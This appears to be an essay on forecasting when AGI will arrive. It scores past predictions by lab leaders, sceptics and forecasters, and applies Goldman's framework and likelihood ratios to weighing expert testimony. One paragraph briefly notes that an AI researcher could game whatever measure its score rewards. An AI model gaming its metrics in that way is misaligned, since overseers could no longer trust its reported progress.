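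The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is likely. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he imagines a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice. He argues that the country would stay poor because the world doesn't want enough of that advice. He also points out that the total pay of programmers (their number times their wages) has not noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to if AI made programmers much more productive. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because total pay would rise only if customers wanted a lot more software once it got cheaper and companies didn't replace programmers with AI.

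Patel expects narrow progress to become general because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also worked for generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and these models now help in many other fields. He says GPT-6 still can't edit his videos but is better than GPT-3 at practically everything. He imagines AI researchers making as much progress in a single year as separates those two models.

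The historical record supports Patel to a point, but people chose which methods to pursue, partly for their breadth, whereas an AI researcher would pursue whatever its score rewards. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, made this objection, arguing that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. Patel suggested some measures that would be hard to game, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The second would be an excellent test, but nobody could use it to guide day-to-day research, because every model would fail for years and the failures would not show which model was closer to succeeding.

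### Organisations change at their own speed

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much of what the labs say about the technology. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities.

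Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many chief executives of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second, as when they predict a century of progress in a few years. People who mainly want to protect existing professions and rules have the opposite scores. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who score high on both.

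Kapoor and colleagues give the example of someone who predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a critic who answers that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds the drugs. They think the critic is right about the obstacle but overlooks that people can change how they test drugs. People might, for example, simulate more of the testing on computers or reform the regulators.

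None of this implies a late date for AGI. Suppose AGI arrives in December 2028 and designs a successful drug the same week. If the trials take eight years, patients get the drug at the start of 2037, but a forecast of AGI in 2028 would still have been correct. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", so a slow spread is compatible with an enormous eventual effect.

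Definitions of AGI can blur the distinction between ability and adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires the system to be on sale, so hesitation by companies or regulators could delay AGI under that definition. Cunningham and colleagues apply the distinction to research, noting that a lab might keep its human researchers after AI could replace them, because of regulation or habit.

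The effects may also come in jumps. Noah Smith argues that a technology usually changes little in an industry until it is useful enough to be worth adopting, then raises productivity there very fast, and then stops raising it. He cites studies of electrification and of computer-controlled machines. If he is right, little visible effect on the economy in 2027 would be weak evidence about how capable AI had become or how it would affect the economy in 2029, since many industries could be just short of the point where AI is worth adopting.

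Slow adoption by organisations delays many of the benefits of AGI without delaying all of the dangers. A hospital must persuade doctors, patients and regulators before it uses an AI, but a criminal can use one to break into the hospital's computers without anyone's approval. Organisations that are also slow to repair their software may make the dangers worse.

Slow adoption could delay AGI itself by leaving labs with less money for chips. One model by Cunningham and colleagues includes a feedback loop through the wider economy, in which useful AI raises output and the extra output funds more chips and data. Hanson thinks AI companies' revenue has levelled off far below what would justify their spending, and mentions fears of a crash. If customers adopt AI too slowly to support that spending, labs will have to buy fewer chips, and anyone who thinks progress depends on chips should then expect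 AGI later.

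## Whose forecasts have been accurate so far

Nobody can yet judge whether a forecast of AGI is right or wrong. But forecasters on every side have also predicted smaller things, such as test scores, company revenue and the solution of famous problems, and many of those predictions can now be checked.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

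In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that he had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem arrived in September 2026, so Todd's score is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86. A forecast of 80% would have scored 0.04. If AI had solved no such problem by the deadline, Todd's forecast would have scored 0.005 and the 80% forecast 0.64.

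Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by giving the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected score to 0.30, which is worse. Because a single answer shows little about a forecaster's skill, researchers average the score over many questions.

Many AI forecasts give only a date, and one way to score them is to divide the predicted wait by the actual wait. A ratio above 1 means the event came sooner than expected. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a mathematics problem of this sort was about 2054. The predicted wait was about 29 years and the actual wait was 21 months, which gives a ratio of about 17.

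### Todd's comparison

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what actually happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
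| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
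| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

FrontierMath consists of problems that take experts hours or days. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score rose from about 10% at the start of 2025 to about 25% that October. Todd's forecast of 32% therefore allowed for only a few more points in over a year, and he was more optimistic than most people who answered the same question.

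He blames two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and because he wasn't sure this would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed amount in each period, when they were closer to being multiplied by a fixed factor. On a steady trend of this kind, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% would later go from 10% to 20% in the same length of time, not from 10% to 12%. A score that goes from 10% to 25% in nine months would reach about 62% in another nine, although growth has to slow as the score nears 100%.

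Todd's account of the time horizon needs a small correction. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. In May METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos, which was above the public's forecast and close to the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

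The same answers do not fit Todd's ranking. Superforecasters gave a slightly longer horizon than experts did, and they expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters had predicted the slowest progress of any group on many of the 2025 questions, but by the following spring they predicted faster progress than experts did on this one.

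Todd's revenue figures have been more accurate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #190* (2026), gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year, which is close to Todd's $65 billion for September. But revenue also shows why extending the steepest available trend is risky. In July Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, noted in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic's revenue had lately been growing 85-fold a year and would equal the world's GDP in early 2028 if this continued. At that pace, the $47 billion a year Anthropic was earning in May would have passed $200 billion by September, about three times the real figure.

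Todd's comparison has other limitations. He scored his own forecasts, chose which measures to write about, and ranked the groups by judgement rather than by average Brier score. Several of his examples also reflect one surprise. After labs trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the models did unexpectedly well at mathematics and programming. Anyone who didn't foresee this would have been wrong about FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the open problems.

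Todd says most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. He has both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In the spring he estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos would have an 80% horizon of about six hours, nearly twice what METR measured. He also thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high.

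He suggests a rule of thumb that whatever company leaders predicted for six months' time took between 6 and 18 months. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast named a date about 22 months away, so the rule gives a range from January 2027 to September 2030. The true range should probably be wider, because the rule is about short forecasts of products and skills, while Anthropic's is a long forecast of something nobody has built.

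Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate detailed scenarios. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, says events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. But revenue is well ahead of the scenario, and Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead too.

### Testing Anthropic's early-2027 forecast

Anthropic published no milestones that would show whether its forecast of powerful AI was on course. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked some out. He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote scientific research at almost any company, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027, he will consider the forecast false.

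He based his milestones on the events in *AI 2027*, where AI of about this strength appears in September 2027. He judged that by October 2025 the real world had reached the scenario's June 2025. The scenario's remaining 27 months of events then had to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, about 60% of the original time.

| Date | What a forecast of powerful AI in March 2027 would require |
|---|---|
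| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers 1.3 times as fast |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times; tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times; tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the row for March, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and AI usually managing tasks nearly a day long. He gave a 15% chance that engineers would be more than ten times as fast by then.

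The December milestone has not been reached. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists their research. Sam McCandlish, summarising METR's conclusions in a statement that ETV Bharat published, wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours. For Anthropic's forecast to come true, AI would have to progress from this level to doing all of a lab's research within months.

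Task length gives a closer comparison. Greenblatt estimated that AI's 50% horizon on real engineering work inside a lab was half as long as on METR's benchmark, or about 1.5 hours in October 2025. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed benchmark tasks of 12 to 24 hours, and half of that is 6 to 12. The horizon had therefore doubled two or three times in nine months. Anthropic's forecast required nearly six doublings by June. Greenblatt's own forecast required only two or three by December, so on this measure he was much nearer the truth but several months too slow. (OpenAI's internal data imply only about two hours in October, which would make even Greenblatt too fast, though they also count failures caused by vague requests.)

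How much AI has sped up engineers is much harder to judge. Staff surveys are weak evidence, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. In the spring, Greenblatt estimated that the true gain in labour productivity from Mythos was about 1.6 times, well below the fourfold gain that staff reported. His estimate implies progress close to what he had expected. Kwa (2026) estimated that researchers' gain from coding agents in the second quarter was more than twofold, though he says that others at METR disagree. That is not far short of the "almost 3 times" that Anthropic's forecast required for June.

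Greenblatt's low estimate is hard to reconcile with METR's later findings, given his own reasoning. He had argued that making engineers effectively ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because so much else limits research. METR's central estimates imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 70% faster by October. If both figures are right and AI helps mainly with engineering, Anthropic has already reached the tenfold gain in engineering speed that he considered unlikely. More plausibly, one of the figures is wrong or AI is also helping with the rest of the research.

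He clearly underestimated progress on some other measures. He expected AI companies to earn about $100 billion a year by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached that total ten months sooner. He also underestimated how well AI would do on large software projects whose results are easy to check. Anthropic's forecast, as he reconstructed it, required AI to complete huge projects of this kind, such as rewriting a compiler from scratch, by October or November 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he describes Claude writing a C compiler almost by itself before April. In his own trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two projects, though the code was poor. He had expected AI's time horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's benchmark, and now thought it was about 20 times as long.

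Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 underestimated what AI could do, but it was still more accurate than the path Anthropic's forecast implied. He and Anthropic agreed more closely about software work that can be checked than about the rest of what a lab does, and the rest has kept AI from reaching the December milestone.

The forecast is still open because July 2027 has not come, and a lab could in principle reach powerful AI before outsiders found out. Under the looser wording in Anthropic's submission, the deadline could be the end of 2027. Anthropic also never stated a probability. If it meant 50%, its Brier score will be 0.25 either way, while Greenblatt's 6% will score 0.004 if powerful AI fails to arrive and 0.88 if it does. Deliberate slowdowns also make the forecast harder to judge, but Anthropic's six-week delay began too late to explain why AI had not taken over research engineering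 by December.

### Misses by lab leaders and sceptics

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. That November, Greenblatt judged that the first prediction had not come true, but acknowledged that the situation was "somewhat complicated". Wiblin reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's code at 80%. If the share was still below 90% then, the change Amodei predicted in three to six months was taking at least 15, and the ratio of predicted to actual time was 0.4 or less.

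He was right about the direction, and much closer than anyone who expected programmers to reject the tools. But the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much faster research is going. In the autumn of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code Anthropic's staff saved, the staff reported working only 20% to 40% faster.

In his best-known forecast about jobs, Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10% or 20%. Employment shows no such effect so far, but the forecast runs until 2030. Earlier forecasts of this type have done badly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was then working part-time at Google, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States has since grown,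 according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue.

Sceptics made some of the largest errors of the past two years. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was, according to Todd, among the few who foresaw AI's advance in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189* (2026) that by early October 2026 OpenAI had published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average budget of three hours of computing per problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

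In the autumn of 2025, sceptics also commonly argued that AI agents would stay too unreliable for serious work without continual learning or some other fundamental change. Wiblin recalls that within about two months Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had led tens of thousands of programmers to hand whole projects to AI, yet he could find no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. As far as he knows, the best explanation is still that larger models and more reinforcement learning made errors rarer at each step.

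A small improvement in reliability at each step can suddenly make an agent much better at long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a 100-step task only 13% of the time, because 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. A critic could be right that agents fail at most long tasks and still misjudge how much the agents need to improve.

The events of that winter contradict the claim that agents could not become useful without continual learning, but continual learning may still matter for AGI.

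### Forecasters who changed their minds

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said working ones were a decade away. Two months later, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin had prepared an explanation of why experts' timelines were getting longer, and says it may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. Ajeya Cotra made forecasts for all of 2026 on 14 January. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that by February her predictions about software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

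Greenblatt moved his forecast later, then earlier. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that departed from the existing trend. In April 2026 he nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028.

The *AI 2027* forecasters also changed direction. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks their median dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. During 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic all moved their medians later, towards FutureSearch's more cautious forecast, which looked right for most of the year. In the first quarter of 2026, new evidence persuaded Kokotajlo and Lifland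 that their previous forecasts had been closer to the truth, and they moved back towards earlier dates.

A forecaster can reverse direction without having made a mistake. Greenblatt had said in advance that he would push his dates slightly later if 2026 went roughly as he expected, and make them much earlier if progress was surprisingly fast. Suppose a forecaster gives full automation by some date a 15% chance. There is an 80% chance that the coming year will be ordinary, which would lower the forecast to 12%, and a 20% chance that it will be surprisingly fast, which would raise it to 27%. The average is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 27%, or 15%, the same as the current forecast. This forecaster will usually move their dates a little later and occasionally move them much earlier.

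Reversals show how little evidence can move these dates. Greenblatt, Karpathy and Wiblin were all reacting largely to coding agents released within a few months of one another, so they agree that progress was faster than they expected partly because they saw the same evidence. It is also unclear whether they had been too slow to react to earlier evidence or are now giving the latest models too much weight.

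Kokotajlo's longest set of forecasts has been more accurate than these changes of mind suggest. In 2021, before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast for the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) compares it with events up to April 2025 and finds it broadly right. Kokotajlo expected US limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen. The reviewer was working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027* and chose which predictions to discuss, so this is a friendly assessment. Still, he predicted both mistimed events too late, and people usually expect the opposite error from someone with short timelines.

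### Seventy years of earlier predictions

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field who later won a Nobel prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists many other predictions. If a predicted event has not happened, the ratio below is the highest value still possible at the end of 2026.

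| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 10 years | 39 years | 0.26 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work | 20 years | Over 61 years | At most 0.33 |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more likely than not | 35 years | Over 61 years | At most 0.57 |
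| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine with an average person's general intelligence | 3 to 8 years | Over 56 years | At most 0.14 |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | 22 years | Over 38 years | At most 0.58 |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 30 years | Over 33 years | At most 0.91 |

The archive marks all six forecasts as wrong, but some were much further off than others. Minsky's was off by a factor of at least seven. If superhuman AI arrives in 2030, it will have taken 37 years rather than the 30 Vinge predicted. That would be an excellent forecast over such a long period, and proportionally more accurate than Amodei's forecast about code.

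The archive can't show how often AI forecasters are right, because it includes only predictions that have failed or are still open. It even counts a goal that Mark Zuckerberg set for his company in 2016 as a failed forecast. It omits predictions that AI would never do something or would take far longer than it did.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, which critics of AI forecasting often repeated as evidence that expertise was worthless.

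That comparison was wrong. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced the mistake to an error in handling the spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts classified the forecasters again, people working specifically on general AI expected it earlier than other AI researchers did. This doesn't show which group was more accurate, since AGI had not arrived by any of the dates that had passed. It does suggest that people who choose to work on AGI were already more optimistic than their colleagues well before any of them could see unreleased models at a frontier lab.

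### From benchmarks to AGI

Good forecasts of benchmarks and revenue over 18 months are only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting AGI. AGI will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can build a track record of forecasting it. A forecaster who has done well on smaller questions deserves more trust about AGI only if their AGI forecast relies on the same understanding of AI that made their earlier forecasts accurate.

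The link between benchmark scores and practical usefulness has often been weak. Language models beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out. Time horizons, the task lengths at which AI succeeds half the time, have a similar gap. Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that AI always completes about a third of tasks of that length, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Someone could predict the time horizon perfectly and still not know when AI would be able to complete that last third.

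People can also agree about the next two years but disagree about AGI. Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by the end of 2027. If it can, he and Kokotajlo could both claim a successful forecast, but the result would do little to settle their dispute about an intelligence explosion.

Chess shows that forecasting a benchmark result can be very different from forecasting general intelligence. Researchers once regarded chess as a test of general intelligence, and Simon and Newell's predicted date for a computer champion was 29 years too early. A forecaster who had correctly named 1997 would have been right about the most famous benchmark of the day, but the machine that won, IBM's Deep Blue, could only play chess.

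## How an outsider can weigh conflicting experts

An outsider can't check most claims about unreleased models, so they have to rely partly on judging the people who make them. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert more than another without first becoming an expert. He suggests looking at the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, how other experts rate them (including through formal credentials), what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

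### Arguments, credentials and track records

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot check it, and exoteric if a novice can. The claim that a lab will run short of computing power for experiments next year is esoteric. A novice can check whether a forecaster has dropped robotics from a definition of AGI, or whether a newspaper has compared one forecast's most likely year with another's median. Careful readers can catch many mistakes of this kind, but the main dispute is about esoteric claims.

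Readers can also watch how experts handle each other's objections. If one expert rebuts every point and gets no answer, Goldman counts that as some evidence that this expert knows more, though he warns that a skilled debater can give the same impression by being polished. This helps to weed out weak advocates, but it helps less with the best-informed people on each side, who usually have answers ready. When Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated in November 2026, listeners learned which premise they disagreed on, but not who was right.

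Credentials are hard to use here because none certifies skill at predicting when AGI will arrive. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement among established experts that someone has mastered the methods they consider basic. A research job at a frontier lab certifies skill at building models, while the title of superforecaster certifies skill at estimating probabilities, mostly about geopolitics. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, and that experts are prone to much the same biases. This general finding doesn't measure how well AI researchers forecast, but it is a reason not to treat a research job as a forecasting qualification.

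Different parts of a forecast call for different expertise. People who train models are better guides to what the next model will do and whether a known problem is close to being solved. Practised forecasters should be better at allowing for delays and at noticing when five steps are each likely but unlikely to all happen. Assessing a two-year timeline takes both skills. Skilled forecasters don't always predict late dates. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has one of the best forecasting records and some of the earliest timelines.

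Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In his example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in 2130, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such predictions right can conclude that the person knows something, without understanding how. He adds that a correct answer means more when there were many possible answers, because it is less likely to be luck. On that reasoning, a detailed scenario that comes true is better evidence of skill than one correct yes-or-no forecast, provided someone also counts the scenario's misses.

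Outsiders can now check many smaller predictions about AI against what happened, and no group has been right about all of them. The date of AGI's arrival will be known only once it has arrived, when forecasts of it will no longer be of any use.

A later reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, questions whether assessing the experts reliably leads a novice to a better-justified judgement. This objection is serious for a juror, who must choose between two witnesses. But someone thinking about AGI can give each side some weight and settle on a probability in between, so weak evidence about the experts can still be useful.

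### How far one statement should move a belief

Testimony is evidence, and its strength depends on how much more likely the expert would be to say something if it were true than if it were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. To apply it, turn the starting belief into odds and multiply:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is less than two years away, which is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. An insider then says "two years". If the insider would be 90% likely to say so if it were true, and 60% likely if it were false, the outsider multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds rise to 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%.

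Now suppose a well-known sceptic announces that they now accept the two-year timeline. The sceptic might be 50% likely to do this if the timeline were correct and 10% likely if it were wrong. The announcement is then five times as likely if the timeline is correct, so the outsider's belief rises from 20% to about 56%. The sceptic is less likely than the insider to recognise that AGI is close, but the sceptic's announcement is much stronger evidence because the sceptic would be so unlikely to make it if AGI were not close.

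The same invented numbers also show what to conclude when people don't say these things.

| What the outsider learns | Chance if AGI is under two years away | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insider says "two years" | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| The insider gives a later date | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |
| A particular sceptic is won over | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
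| That sceptic is not won over | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 12% |
| At least one of 20 sceptics is won over | Nearly 100% | 88% | 1.14 | 22% |

If most insiders would say "two years" regardless of the evidence, an insider who gives a later date deserves attention. Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, is one example.

The last row is a reason for caution about news stories of sceptics changing their minds. If 20 sceptics each had an independent 10% chance of changing their minds for bad reasons, at least one would probably do so even if AGI were far away, and reporters would interview that one. A sceptic's change of mind is strong evidence only if the outsider was already following that sceptic or also counts the sceptics who did not change their minds. The sceptic's new forecast matters too. Dwarkesh Patel has moved to superintelligence by 2030, which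 is a big change but still not a two-year timeline.

People will disagree about the 90% and the 60%. The second figure, the chance that the person would say the same thing if AGI were twenty years away, usually matters more, and people tend to forget it. An outsider can often estimate it fairly well from the person's past statements, job and friends.

### Why a thousand colleagues are not a thousand witnesses

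An outsider who treats each insider as a fresh source of information, when the insiders are colleagues, will become too confident. If ten insiders each supplied a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would raise a 20% belief to 94%. With a thousand insiders, the same calculation would make the outsider practically certain.

Goldman measures what a second expert's agreement adds by dividing the chance that the second would agree with the first if the first is right by the chance that the second would agree if the first is wrong. A guru's blind follower would agree 100% of the time in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds nothing. The same is true of someone who agrees with a colleague 80% of the time, whether the colleague is right or wrong.

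Lab staff think for themselves, but they see the same internal charts, use the same unreleased models and discuss them with each other. Suppose hearing one insider predict AGI within two years raises an outsider's belief in that timeline from 20% to about 27%. If a second insider would agree with the first 95% of the time when the timeline is correct and 90% of the time when it is wrong, hearing from both raises the belief to only about 28%. Two fully independent insiders would raise it to about 36%.

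Hiring also biases the forecasts of lab staff. If a lab attracted only people who already expected AGI soon, nearly all of its staff would predict an early date whatever the evidence showed, so their agreement would reflect recruitment more than the state of AI. Outsiders can learn more from staff who arrived as doubters and changed their minds, or from believers who left because progress disappointed them. No survey has followed such people over time.

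According to Goldman, a second expert adds real weight if they reached the same conclusion from separate evidence, or if they examined the first expert's reasons critically enough to catch a mistake. Measurements at OpenAI are separate evidence from measurements at Anthropic. METR's study of Anthropic used the company's data, but it still adds some weight because its researchers had expected little acceleration and could have rejected the company's account. The AI Futures Project's November forecast adds less because it relies on METR's study.

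Sceptics' forecasts depend on one another too. Goldman notes that people in the same field very often share an influence, even if they haven't directly persuaded one another. Professors who learned their caution from the same history of failed promises, and who expect ridicule if they abandon it, do not provide independent evidence for a late date. So neither a majority in a survey of researchers nor a long list of lab employees can settle the question by numbers alone. A smaller group can deserve more weight if its members are more reliable and more independent.

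### Do insiders exaggerate for money?

The labs need enormous sums from investors, and a company that seems close to AGI can raise money more easily. To show how much funding can matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may have arisen because companies paid to study their most promising drugs, not because their funding biased the conclusions. Either way, a favourable report funded by a company was weaker evidence than one funded by a nonprofit.

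Financial interest weakens testimony by making someone more likely to say a thing even if it is false. If that chance rises from 60% to 90% in the example above, the insider's statement has a ratio of 1 and can be ignored. Critics who show that an executive profits from a forecast have given a reason to disregard it, but they still need evidence that AGI is far away.

In August 2026 Anthropic described its progress more cautiously in public than in private, the opposite of what we would expect if labs exaggerate for investors. In its public risk report, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup had already exceeded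 two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. A company bent on impressing investors before what KSL described as potentially the biggest initial public offering ever would have chosen the bolder wording, unless it cared more about avoiding the safety obligations that a factor of two would bring.

Share sales reveal little about what the seller expects, and less than people on either side suggest. A company that sells shares to buy chips may expect AGI soon, or may only want investors to think it does. An employee who sells shares may doubt the forecast, may believe it and want cash before the upheaval, or may want to buy a house.

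Calls to slow down look like better evidence of sincerity, because a slowdown would cost the labs money. Dario Amodei called for one in September, about two months before the planned share offering. The Indian Express reports that other lab leaders backed him, but that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, and US President Donald Trump disagreed.

Less flattering explanations are also possible. A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also claiming that it is powerful. A slowdown that applied to everyone would keep the leading companies ahead and could make it harder for newcomers to catch up. An executive may also want a record of having warned people in case something goes wrong. And someone who calls for everyone to slow down risks very little if they expect others to refuse.

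Actions help to distinguish these readings. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next flagship model by at least six weeks and move engineers to safety work has a real but modest cost, and the company might have needed better security anyway. A longer delay while competitors kept going would be hard to explain as marketing. Even that would show only that Amodei means what he says, and sincere people have predicted AGI too early since the 1960s.

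Two other observations count against money as the main explanation. Researchers who spoke anonymously to Severin Field's team gave much the same account as their employers do in public, and some of the shortest timelines come from people who no longer work at a lab. Money may still matter indirectly, because people find it easier to believe in a future that would make their work important and their shares valuable.

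Critics have interests too. Yann LeCun and François Chollet are building alternatives to language models, and they will attract investors and recruits more easily if language models seem to be reaching a dead end. Gary Marcus has spent years predicting the limits of current methods and would lose standing if he were wrong. Huang sells chips and would lose sales in a slowdown. Safety organisations attract donations when people are alarmed, and a writer with subscribers benefits from any strong opinion. Mother Jones, which reported on METR's independence, disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI. Applied evenly, the test weakens nearly everyone's testimony and gives the most weight to people who speak against their own interests, such as a lab researcher who expects a long wait or an academic who risks ridicule by expecting a short one.

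### What private information is worth

Insiders know things that outsiders don't, such as how the next models score and which training methods have started to work. Most of this becomes public within months, so knowing it early matters for a two-year forecast but adds little when planning for 2045.

A lab's advantage over outsiders grows if progress speeds up. Suppose a lab uses its best model for six months before releasing anything as good. If the pace of progress doubled, the same delay would leave outsiders as far behind as a year's delay would have before. Toner and colleagues also warn that a lab may keep its best model to itself for longer once that model becomes important to its research.

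But private information is mostly about the present. No lab has data on what happens after AI takes over its research, because none has reached that point. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus even on how much AI was already contributing. Since insiders with the same data disagree, they can't claim that the data settle the matter.

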